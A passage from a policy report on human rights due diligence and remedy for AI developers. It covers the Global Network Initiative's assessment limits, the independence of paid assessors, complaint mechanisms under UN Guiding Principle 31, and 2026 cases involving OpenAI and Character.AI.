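GNI's effect is also hard to separate from pressure by courts, the press and legislators. The talks began in earnest the year Congress questioned Yahoo and Google about China and Representative Chris Smith introduced the Global Online Freedom Act, a bill to restrict how US companies cooperated with repressive governments. Yahoo started its human rights programme in spring 2008, after a lawsuit and a second hearing but before GNI's launch. A later version of Smith's bill would have exempted GNI members from some of its requirements, which gave companies another reason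 to join. Samway said that the threat of legislation alone may move a company to act.

The response to Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance is another example. In October 2013 six companies wrote to the Senate asking for permission to reveal more about government demands for data. Four of them, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, were GNI members. Apple and AOL were not, so membership cannot fully explain the response.

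EU law now makes it harder to tell whether GNI's voluntary work improves companies' procedures. Google built the Digital Services Act's requirements into risk procedures that GNI's principles had already influenced. GNI regards this as evidence that voluntary work prepares companies for regulation, which is plausible. But any future improvement in Google's procedures may be due to the law.

### What GNI's reviews miss

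GNI found Facebook compliant in its 2015/16 cycle, a period when people in Myanmar were warning the company about deadly hate speech on its platform. The finding did not contradict those warnings, because GNI was examining how Facebook handled government demands, not how its algorithms ranked posts. A favourable decision on an AI developer would have the same limit. It could give some evidence of whether the developer resists police requests for a dissident's chats, but none of whether the model discriminates against job applicants.

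GNI has begun to work on AI. The October 2025 *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* advises companies to assess the impacts of high-risk product launches in detail and publish the findings. It also recommends that AI safety staff take part when a company decides how to answer a government demand. This is good advice, but GNI's members can receive favourable decisions without publishing their assessments.

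Another weakness is that the reviews are periodic. Google's executives began discussing the censored search app Dragonfly in 2016, and a leak exposed it in August 2018. According to Vodafone's *Global Network Initiative (GNI) assessment*, Vodafone, then a member, began preparing that month for its review in GNI's next cycle. GNI now encourages companies to bring it difficult cases between reviews, but the executives who kept Dragonfly from Google's own privacy staff would have been unlikely to do so.

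A review every two or three years is slow compared with the pace of AI releases. *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments* (Yang, 2026) describes a GNI call on which Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law discussed AI agents, systems that act for a user across several services. Her organisation argues that due diligence on agents must continue throughout their use, because they change as they accumulate memory and gain access to new tools. By the time GNI published a decision on an agent, the agent might have changed several times.

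Critics also object to the confidentiality. GNI replies in *Assessment Reports* that it combines cases, and anonymises some, so that companies can keep resisting excessive government demands. This is a strong reason to hide the details of an ongoing dispute, because a government that learned which arguments a company uses, and when the company gives in, could adjust its next demand. The reason is weaker for old cases and for failures unrelated to a government's tactics, such as an order that nobody translated.

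The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, resigned from the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in October 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting data from American internet companies and working to weaken encryption. US law prevented the companies from telling GNI's other members about government surveillance demands, and EFF said it could no longer sign joint statements without knowing what compromises the government had forced on the companies. It also doubted that any audit, however independent, would uncover weaknesses that a government had secretly introduced.

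EFF's objection still applies, since GNI's current rules accept that the law may prevent a company from giving its assessor relevant information. The problem comes mainly from the secrecy laws, and EFF did not get any more information by leaving GNI. But a favourable decision does not assure users that no government has secret access to their chats.

### Consultants paid by the company

Consultants write most published assessments of technology companies, and the companies choose and pay them. BSR reports that it has carried out more than 120 human rights assessments, and its members include large technology companies. It therefore has more experience of this work than almost anyone, and a financial interest in staying on good terms with the industry.

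A company's payment for an assessment doesn't by itself discredit the findings. Companies also pay the auditors who check their accounts, but those auditors work to legal standards and can face penalties for a careless report. Human rights consultants have no equivalent regulator. They may lose the next contract if they are harsh, and they lose little by being too gentle if the report stays private.

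Publication would help correct this, because other experts could compare the consultant's conclusions with the evidence. BSR says few AI assessments have been published in full. The company usually decides what to release after it has seen the findings, so the most embarrassing assessments probably go unpublished.

### Facebook's other country assessments

Facebook published BSR's Myanmar assessment in full in 2018, but it did not treat its later assessments the same way.

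| Country | Assessor | What the company published | Who wrote the published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | BSR | A summary, in May 2020 | BSR |
| Sri Lanka | Article One, a consultancy | A summary, in May 2020 | Article One |
| Indonesia | Article One | A summary, in May 2020 | Article One |
| India | Foley Hoag, a law firm | A few pages in its first human rights report, in July 2022 | Meta |

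A summary can still contain serious criticism if the assessor writes it. Article One found that hate speech and rumours on Facebook might have led to violence against Muslims in Sri Lanka in 2018. Facebook apologised for the harm when it released the summary.

The India assessment was more contentious. In 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a senior Facebook executive in India had opposed applying the hate speech rules to a ruling-party politician. In January 2022 human rights groups asked Meta to release Foley Hoag's report. Meta published its own account that July and said it did not plan to release the full report.

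In its account, Meta acknowledged a risk that its platforms could be connected to hatred and violence, but attributed that risk to third parties. It also noted the allegations of biased moderation and said Foley Hoag had reached no conclusion on them. Ratik Asokan of India Civil Watch International, who had taken part in the assessment, told Reuters Meta seemed to be trying to "whitewash" the findings. Human Rights Watch criticised the account as selective.

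Outsiders can't tell whether Asokan is right without seeing the original assessment. Meta may have summarised Foley Hoag's work fairly, and the firm may have had good reasons to leave out the question of bias. But a company suspected of favouring a governing party should not have written the only public version.

Principle 21 allows a company to withhold information that would endanger people, and participants in India could face reprisals. The Myanmar report kept names confidential to address a similar danger. If that had not been enough in India, Foley Hoag could have written a shorter public version itself, as BSR and Article One did.

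### What outsiders can check without access

Outsiders can learn something about a company from its published policies. Ranking Digital Rights' *Preliminary Standards for Generative AI* describes what a company should disclose if it offers the public a service, such as ChatGPT, that generates text or still images. The group, which compares technology companies' policies on expression and privacy, plans to turn the standards into precise indicators after consulting civil society. The table lists five of the standards and adds a way an outsider might test each one.

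| What the company should disclose | How an outsider could test it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Regular impact assessments, and a commitment to change or end projects likely to harm people | Look for a launch that the company changed or cancelled, with its reasons | Harms it found and ignored |
| Summary findings of internal and independent audits, including areas of concern | Check whether the summary names any specific problem, then test the model for it | Results the company left out |
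| How it engages with groups that represent people at risk, including non-users | Ask those groups whether the account is accurate | What private participants said |
| A clear and prompt way to complain and obtain remedy | File a complaint about a false answer and time the reply | How other people's complaints ended |
| What user data governments can obtain, including anything the company reports to them unprompted | See whether it publishes figures regularly, and for which countries | Secret orders |

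The standard on government access is well suited to chatbots. A developer may report a conversation to the police before they ask for it, for instance because a user seems to be planning an attack. Figures that covered only official requests would omit such reports.

The standards do not apply to models a company uses only internally, or directly to developers that supply models for other companies' products. Ranking Digital Rights also considers only what a company discloses, not what journalists report, so a company with excellent policies could score well while secretly working on another project like Dragonfly. An outsider should therefore read the policies alongside press reports, court records and independent tests of the model.

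### A test of independence

These five questions can help a reader judge how independent a model assessment was.

| Question | A weak answer | A stronger answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The developer picks a consultant who hopes for more work | The developer pays a fixed fee in advance, an outside panel picks the assessor, and the assessor takes no other work from the developer for two years |
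| What access does the assessor get? | Public documents and interviews that the developer arranges | The unreleased model, test results and any employee the assessor asks to see, with a published list of what the developer withheld |
| Who controls publication? | The developer writes a summary after reading the findings | The contract lets the assessor publish by a fixed date, leaving out only what would endanger people or reveal genuine trade secrets |
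| Whom does the assessor consult? | Experts and groups that depend on the developer for money | People at risk, without the developer in the room |
| Who follows up? | The developer reports on its own progress | An outsider checks each recommendation after six months and publishes the result |

GNI does best on follow-up. Its assessors must report whether the company acted on earlier recommendations, and the task force treats this as an important factor in its decision. One-off consultancy reports usually have no such check. GNI does worse on publication, where BSR's Myanmar report is the better model.

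Whom an assessor consults matters especially in AI. Wisniak told the GNI call that frontier companies often overlook marginalised communities and people in the Global Majority (most of the world outside Europe and North America). An assessor whom the developer neither chose nor manages could still overlook them by speaking only to experts in Washington and Brussels.

A developer can ask the assessor to keep the findings confidential until launch day if it is unwilling to show an unreleased model to outsiders who are free to publish. If the developer delays the launch, the assessor should wait too, but only until a date set in the contract. Without that deadline, the developer could keep a report from being published while already using the model internally.

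## Tracking harm and providing remedy after release

Even an independent assessment made before release is partly a forecast, and people will use the model in ways nobody predicted. The developer therefore also has to track what happens after release and repair harm, in line with Principles 20 and 22. To do either quickly, it has to prepare before release.

### What must be ready on release day

By release day, the developer should have an indicator for each of the model's most severe risks. It should reopen the assessment if any indicator crosses a threshold set in advance. It also needs a complaints route that anyone can use and a person on duty who can restrict or withdraw the model.

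| Priority risk | Indicator | What reopens the assessment | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated intimate images | Share of test requests that get past the filter; reports from victims | One confirmed image of a real person | Switch off editing of photographs of people the same day |
| False accusations of crime | Errors in a weekly sample; complaints from the people accused | Two complaints with the same cause | Stop answering questions about crimes by private individuals |
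| Threats in Burmese | Share of test threats that the filter misses | More than 5 per cent | Withdraw Burmese support |
| Government access to chats | Number of demands, by country and offence | The first demand about peaceful speech | Challenge the demand and stop storing new chats in that country |

A single case should be enough to reopen the assessment if the harm is grave or hard to undo. Rates are more useful for common, milder harms.

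Samples can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a chatbot falsely accuses somebody of a crime in 1 of every 10,000 answers about named people. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of these answers has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding a false accusation. If the chatbot gives 10 million such answers a week, it makes about 1,000 false accusations a week. Some of the people accused will find out before the reviewer does, so the developer needs to hear from them.

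A low number of complaints is weak evidence of safety. If a developer receives 40 complaints per million conversations in English and 2 per million in Burmese, the model may be safer in Burmese, or Burmese speakers may be unable to find the complaint form. Running the same tests in both languages would help show which explanation is right. The developer could also look for harm by reading users' chats, but it would have to store them, and stored messages endangered Yahoo's users in China. It can instead rely mostly on its own test requests and keep only the conversations that somebody reports.

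The person who can refuse a release is a natural choice to have the power to restrict the model afterwards, with a deputy for nights and holidays. They should be able to disable a single feature or block access for one customer or country, because someone whose only option is to withdraw the whole model may hesitate too long. The developer should rehearse these restrictions before launch to find out whether they work and how long they take.

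### Principle 31 and the reporting button

Under Principle 29, companies should set up or join a complaints process that people can use directly, without trying another route first. Shift's *Pillar 3* reproduces the official commentary, which gives the process two purposes: alerting the company to problems that its due diligence missed, and allowing it to repair harm before the harm grows. A complaint need not allege a human rights abuse. Most people would just describe the problem, for example "your chatbot says I went to prison", and the developer has to work out which rights are at stake. The process also must not block access to the courts, so a developer should not make people give up their right to sue before they can complain.

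Principle 31 sets eight criteria for an effective process. The table applies them to a hypothetical chatbot feature, a flag under each answer that users can press to mark the answer as harmful and add a comment.

| Criterion | Likely weakness of the flag | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate:** people trust the process, and it is accountable for its fairness | The product team judges complaints about its own work | A separate team handles complaints and reports to the board |
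| **Accessible:** the people it is for know about it and can use it | Only users can see it | A public form in every language the model supports, with no account needed |
| **Predictable:** the steps, time frames and possible outcomes are clear | The user gets an automatic thank-you and nothing else | Published deadlines, such as 24 hours for a threat to life |
| **Equitable:** complainants can get the information and advice they need | The developer holds all the records | The complainant receives the relevant records and free independent advice |
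| **Transparent:** complainants hear about progress, and the public can judge performance | There is no case number | Regular updates, and published results by country and language |
| **Rights-compatible:** outcomes accord with human rights | The developer hides the answer from one user but still gives it to others | It corrects the answer for everyone and makes good any loss |
| **A source of continuous learning:** the company uses complaints to prevent further harm | Nobody looks for patterns | A monthly review that can reopen the assessment |
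| **Based on engagement and dialogue:** the people it is for help to design it, and the two sides discuss a solution | Engineers choose the categories alone | Past victims help to design the form, and complainants can speak to a person |

BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Policies and Enforcement* (2025) lists only the first five criteria when it recommends reporting channels for generative AI. A developer using this shorter list could answer every complaint politely and on time without ever changing the model. BSR usefully adds that people need a way to appeal the company's enforcement mistakes, such as closing an innocent user's account.

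The commentary says that a company cannot legitimately be the only one to decide a complaint against it. The two sides should agree on a solution, or an independent third party should decide. This is difficult at the scale of a popular chatbot. If one in 100,000 of a billion users complained each week, the developer would receive 10,000 complaints. Software could sort them, staff could settle most, and an outside panel could decide grave or disputed cases. Several developers could share the cost of the panel. A public body in Denmark could serve as a partial model. According to Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 31*, an archived comparison of national plans, anyone can complain to it about a company, and it can assign advisers to one or both sides.

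Even a fair complaints process can produce a poor result. A later United Nations report on remedy points out that the Guiding Principles set criteria for these processes but do not explain what counts as an effective remedy.

### A complaint from someone who never used the model

Suppose a former pupil uses a photo-editing tool to turn a teacher's staff photograph into a nude image, then posts it in a group chat. The messaging service that hosts the chat also offers the tool, so the service is the deployer. A small company, the downstream developer, built the tool on a frontier developer's image model. The teacher uses none of these products and learns about the picture when a colleague shows it to her.

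The teacher starts with the messaging service, because its name is on the screen. Its form accepts reports only from account holders, so her colleague files one. The service deletes the post two days later and explains that another company made the tool. That company takes two weeks to reply. It asks for the image's reference number, which only the pupil has, and says that it relies on the model developer's filter. The developer has no form for outsiders, so the teacher finds an email address and writes to it. The developer replies that customers are responsible for their own products, and that it deletes its records after 30 days, so it has none for this image.

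Each reply is partly reasonable. The messaging service cannot retrain the model, the tool company depends on the developer's filter, and quick deletion protects other people's privacy. But after five weeks, the companies have removed only one post. Nobody has looked for copies or stopped the tool from doing the same thing to someone else. If the messaging service had told the other two companies about the complaint on the first day, those companies could have paused deletion of their records.

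BSR's *Practitioner Guidance for Human Rights-Based AI Governance* (2025) divides remedy into five categories. The teacher might need all of them.

| Category | What it could mean for the teacher | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | An apology, and a letter to the school confirming that the picture is fake | All three companies |
| Restitution | Removal of every copy that can still be found | The messaging service, and any other service with a copy |
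| Rehabilitation | Counselling and legal help | Any company that contributed to the harm, by paying for it |
| Compensation | Pay she lost while unable to work | Any company that contributed to the harm |
| Guarantees of non-repetition | A filter that blocks the method the pupil used | The model developer and the tool company |

*What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of responses to AI incidents, defines repair as a range of practices rather than a single event.

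Whether the companies owe the teacher a remedy depends on their safeguards. BSR gives the example of an image app with nothing to stop users from making nude pictures of real people, and says its maker may have contributed to the harm because the misuse was foreseeable. If the tool company and the model developer both had adequate safeguards and the pupil got around them, they would probably be only linked to the harm and would owe her nothing. She could then claim only from the pupil, who may have no money. BSR points out that companies that act early will have fewer harms to remedy, which gives them a good reason to do so, but that doesn't help victims in her position. Developers could set up a shared fund for them, with independent checks on its spending to avoid the problems of the Yahoo Human Rights Fund.

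### The single point of contact

BSR proposes that when a remedy requires several companies, one of them should have the duty to coordinate it. This single point of contact would organise each company's part and keep the victim informed, which should prevent "finger-pointing". BSR expects that this will usually be the company that deals directly with the affected person, which in the teacher's case would be the messaging service.

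The proposal would have saved her weeks of letters, but it has several difficulties:

- Someone who never used the model may not deal directly with any of the companies. If the pupil had printed the picture and pinned it to a noticeboard, the teacher would not have known whom to contact.
- The closest company may be the weakest. BSR acknowledges that many deployers and downstream developers are small and lack the resources or skills to address risks. A company with three employees cannot make a frontier developer retrain its model.
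- The contact may itself be at fault, which gives it a reason to settle cheaply or blame a supplier.
- Coordination can spread the harm. The teacher may not want three companies to have the picture, though they could exchange a digital fingerprint of it instead.
- With published weights, the company offering the tool may be anonymous, and the developer may have no contract with it.

A developer that hosts its model can solve some of these problems through its contracts. It can require whichever company first receives a complaint to accept it and notify the others within a day, so that they all keep their records. If that company has not resolved the complaint within 14 days, the developer should take over as the contact, and the companies can settle later who pays. This is more work for the developer than BSR proposes, but the developer is the only company connected to every product built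 on its model, and it is usually best able to pay for the work.

### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

People who cannot get an answer from a company, or do not trust it to give one, may turn to the courts or other public bodies, as Rohingya refugees did after Facebook refused a request for remedy. Public authorities can also act on their behalf.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, four months after Florida sued. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of misleading the public about how safe ChatGPT was, especially for children. The complaints allege that the chatbot reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or did not try to prevent them. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading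 age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

The courts have yet to decide the states' allegations, and OpenAI's description of its protections is likewise the account of a party to the suits. The suits also do not establish that the people harmed had first tried to complain to OpenAI, so they do not prove that its complaints process failed.

The allegations expose a weakness in any process that relies on users to report harm. Someone whose delusions a chatbot encourages may think its answers are the only ones that make sense, and would have no reason to report them as harmful. A parent, partner or doctor is more likely to notice the danger, so the developer needs a way for them to report it and staff who can respond without showing them the user's private chats.

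A court can order a company to disclose internal records and change its conduct, which a complaints process cannot do. But a case may take years, and a penalty may go to the state instead of the victims.

### The climate complaint to UN experts

In early December 2026 the environmental law group ClientEarth and the Dutch think tank Leitmotiv complained to UN human rights experts about OpenAI's greenhouse gas emissions. The complaint went to the Working Group on Business and Human Rights and the Special Rapporteur on climate change, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *OpenAI faces complaint to UN Special Procedures*. Leitmotiv's *Leading AI company OpenAI faces legal action over climate impact* (2026) says the two groups want the experts to clarify OpenAI's responsibilities for climate change and what information it must publish. They argue that OpenAI's business contributes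 to harm to many rights, including the rights to life, health, food and water.

The experts are not a court, although Leitmotiv describes the complaint as a "legal test". They have not ruled on it. They could next send OpenAI an "allegation letter" asking for answers, but this would not mean that they agreed with the complaint. The Guiding Principles are only soft law, though Nowak and van Veen, who work for the two groups, write that companies are "bound" by standards that include them. ClientEarth still hopes that support from the experts would help it in later court cases against AI companies.

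Bot Mutiny's *ClientEarth and Leitmotiv File UN Complaint Over OpenAI Emissions, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "working with partners who prioritize clean energy" and had a responsibility to reduce its climate impact. OpenAI has filed some emissions figures with California regulators but declined to share them with WIRED. The complainants' estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED, gives it as more than 127 million tons by 2030, about a tenth higher than the figure in Leitmotiv's press release.

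An ordinary complaints process works poorly for climate harm. A farmer who loses a crop to drought cannot show that OpenAI's emissions caused the loss, because many other sources contributed. BSR argues that cumulative harms like this need cooperation between companies, governments, courts and nonprofits. But OpenAI could publish its emissions figures and a plan to reduce them without waiting for a UN letter or settling how much it owes anyone. This would meet much of what the two groups are asking for.

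### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A complaints process is of little use if the company running it shuts down. Character.AI, which lets users talk to artificial companions and was once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) that the company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used its service.

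Character.AI users' conversations then became part of the dispute over the company's assets. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of the chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, but the sale still needs the court's approval. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's announcement, states that the service will continue and that user data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

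Excluding children's data from a sale protects their privacy, but somebody still has to preserve any chats that bereaved families need as evidence. Adults who confided in an AI companion may not want a new owner to have their conversations either. US bankruptcy courts can let a buyer take a company's assets free of many existing claims. People seeking compensation may then have to compete with other creditors for what remains of the old company.

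A new owner takes on the responsibility to respect users' rights, but this does not guarantee that it will pay for earlier harm. A developer should therefore prepare for a sale or bankruptcy while it still has money:

- Put money for future claims in a trust, or buy insurance that would still pay out after a bankruptcy.
- Promise in the terms of use that it will not transfer chats without each user's consent, and delete those it does not need.
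- Name an independent custodian for records that victims may need as evidence.
- Require any buyer to take over open complaints, safeguards and the contact address.

A bankruptcy court may not enforce all of these promises, so the first two are safest if the developer acts on them early, since creditors cannot sell chats that the developer has already deleted.

### Harms that remedy cannot repair

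Some victims can largely return to their earlier position, but others cannot.

| Harm | What remedy can do | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's wrong advice delays a benefit payment | Pay the missing money with interest | The weeks without it |
| A false accusation costs someone a job | Correct the answer, inform the employer and pay lost wages | What other people still believe |
| A fabricated intimate image circulates | Remove known copies and pay for support | The copies that strangers keep |
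| Stalkers use a model with published weights | Warn victims, pay for their protection and improve the next model | The spread of the weights |
| Chat records help to imprison a dissident | Pay for lawyers, support the family and press for release | The years in prison |
| A user dies after a chatbot encourages suicide | Compensate the family and change the product | The death |

A complaints process or fund cannot make up for a missing safeguard against the irreparable harms at the bottom of the table, because planning to compensate the families of people who die does not reduce the risk to anyone's life. Before release, the developer should record beside each of these harms the safeguard that will prevent it and the evidence that the safeguard works. If any of these harms has no convincing entry, the person who approves releases should refuse the release or remove the feature that creates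 the danger.
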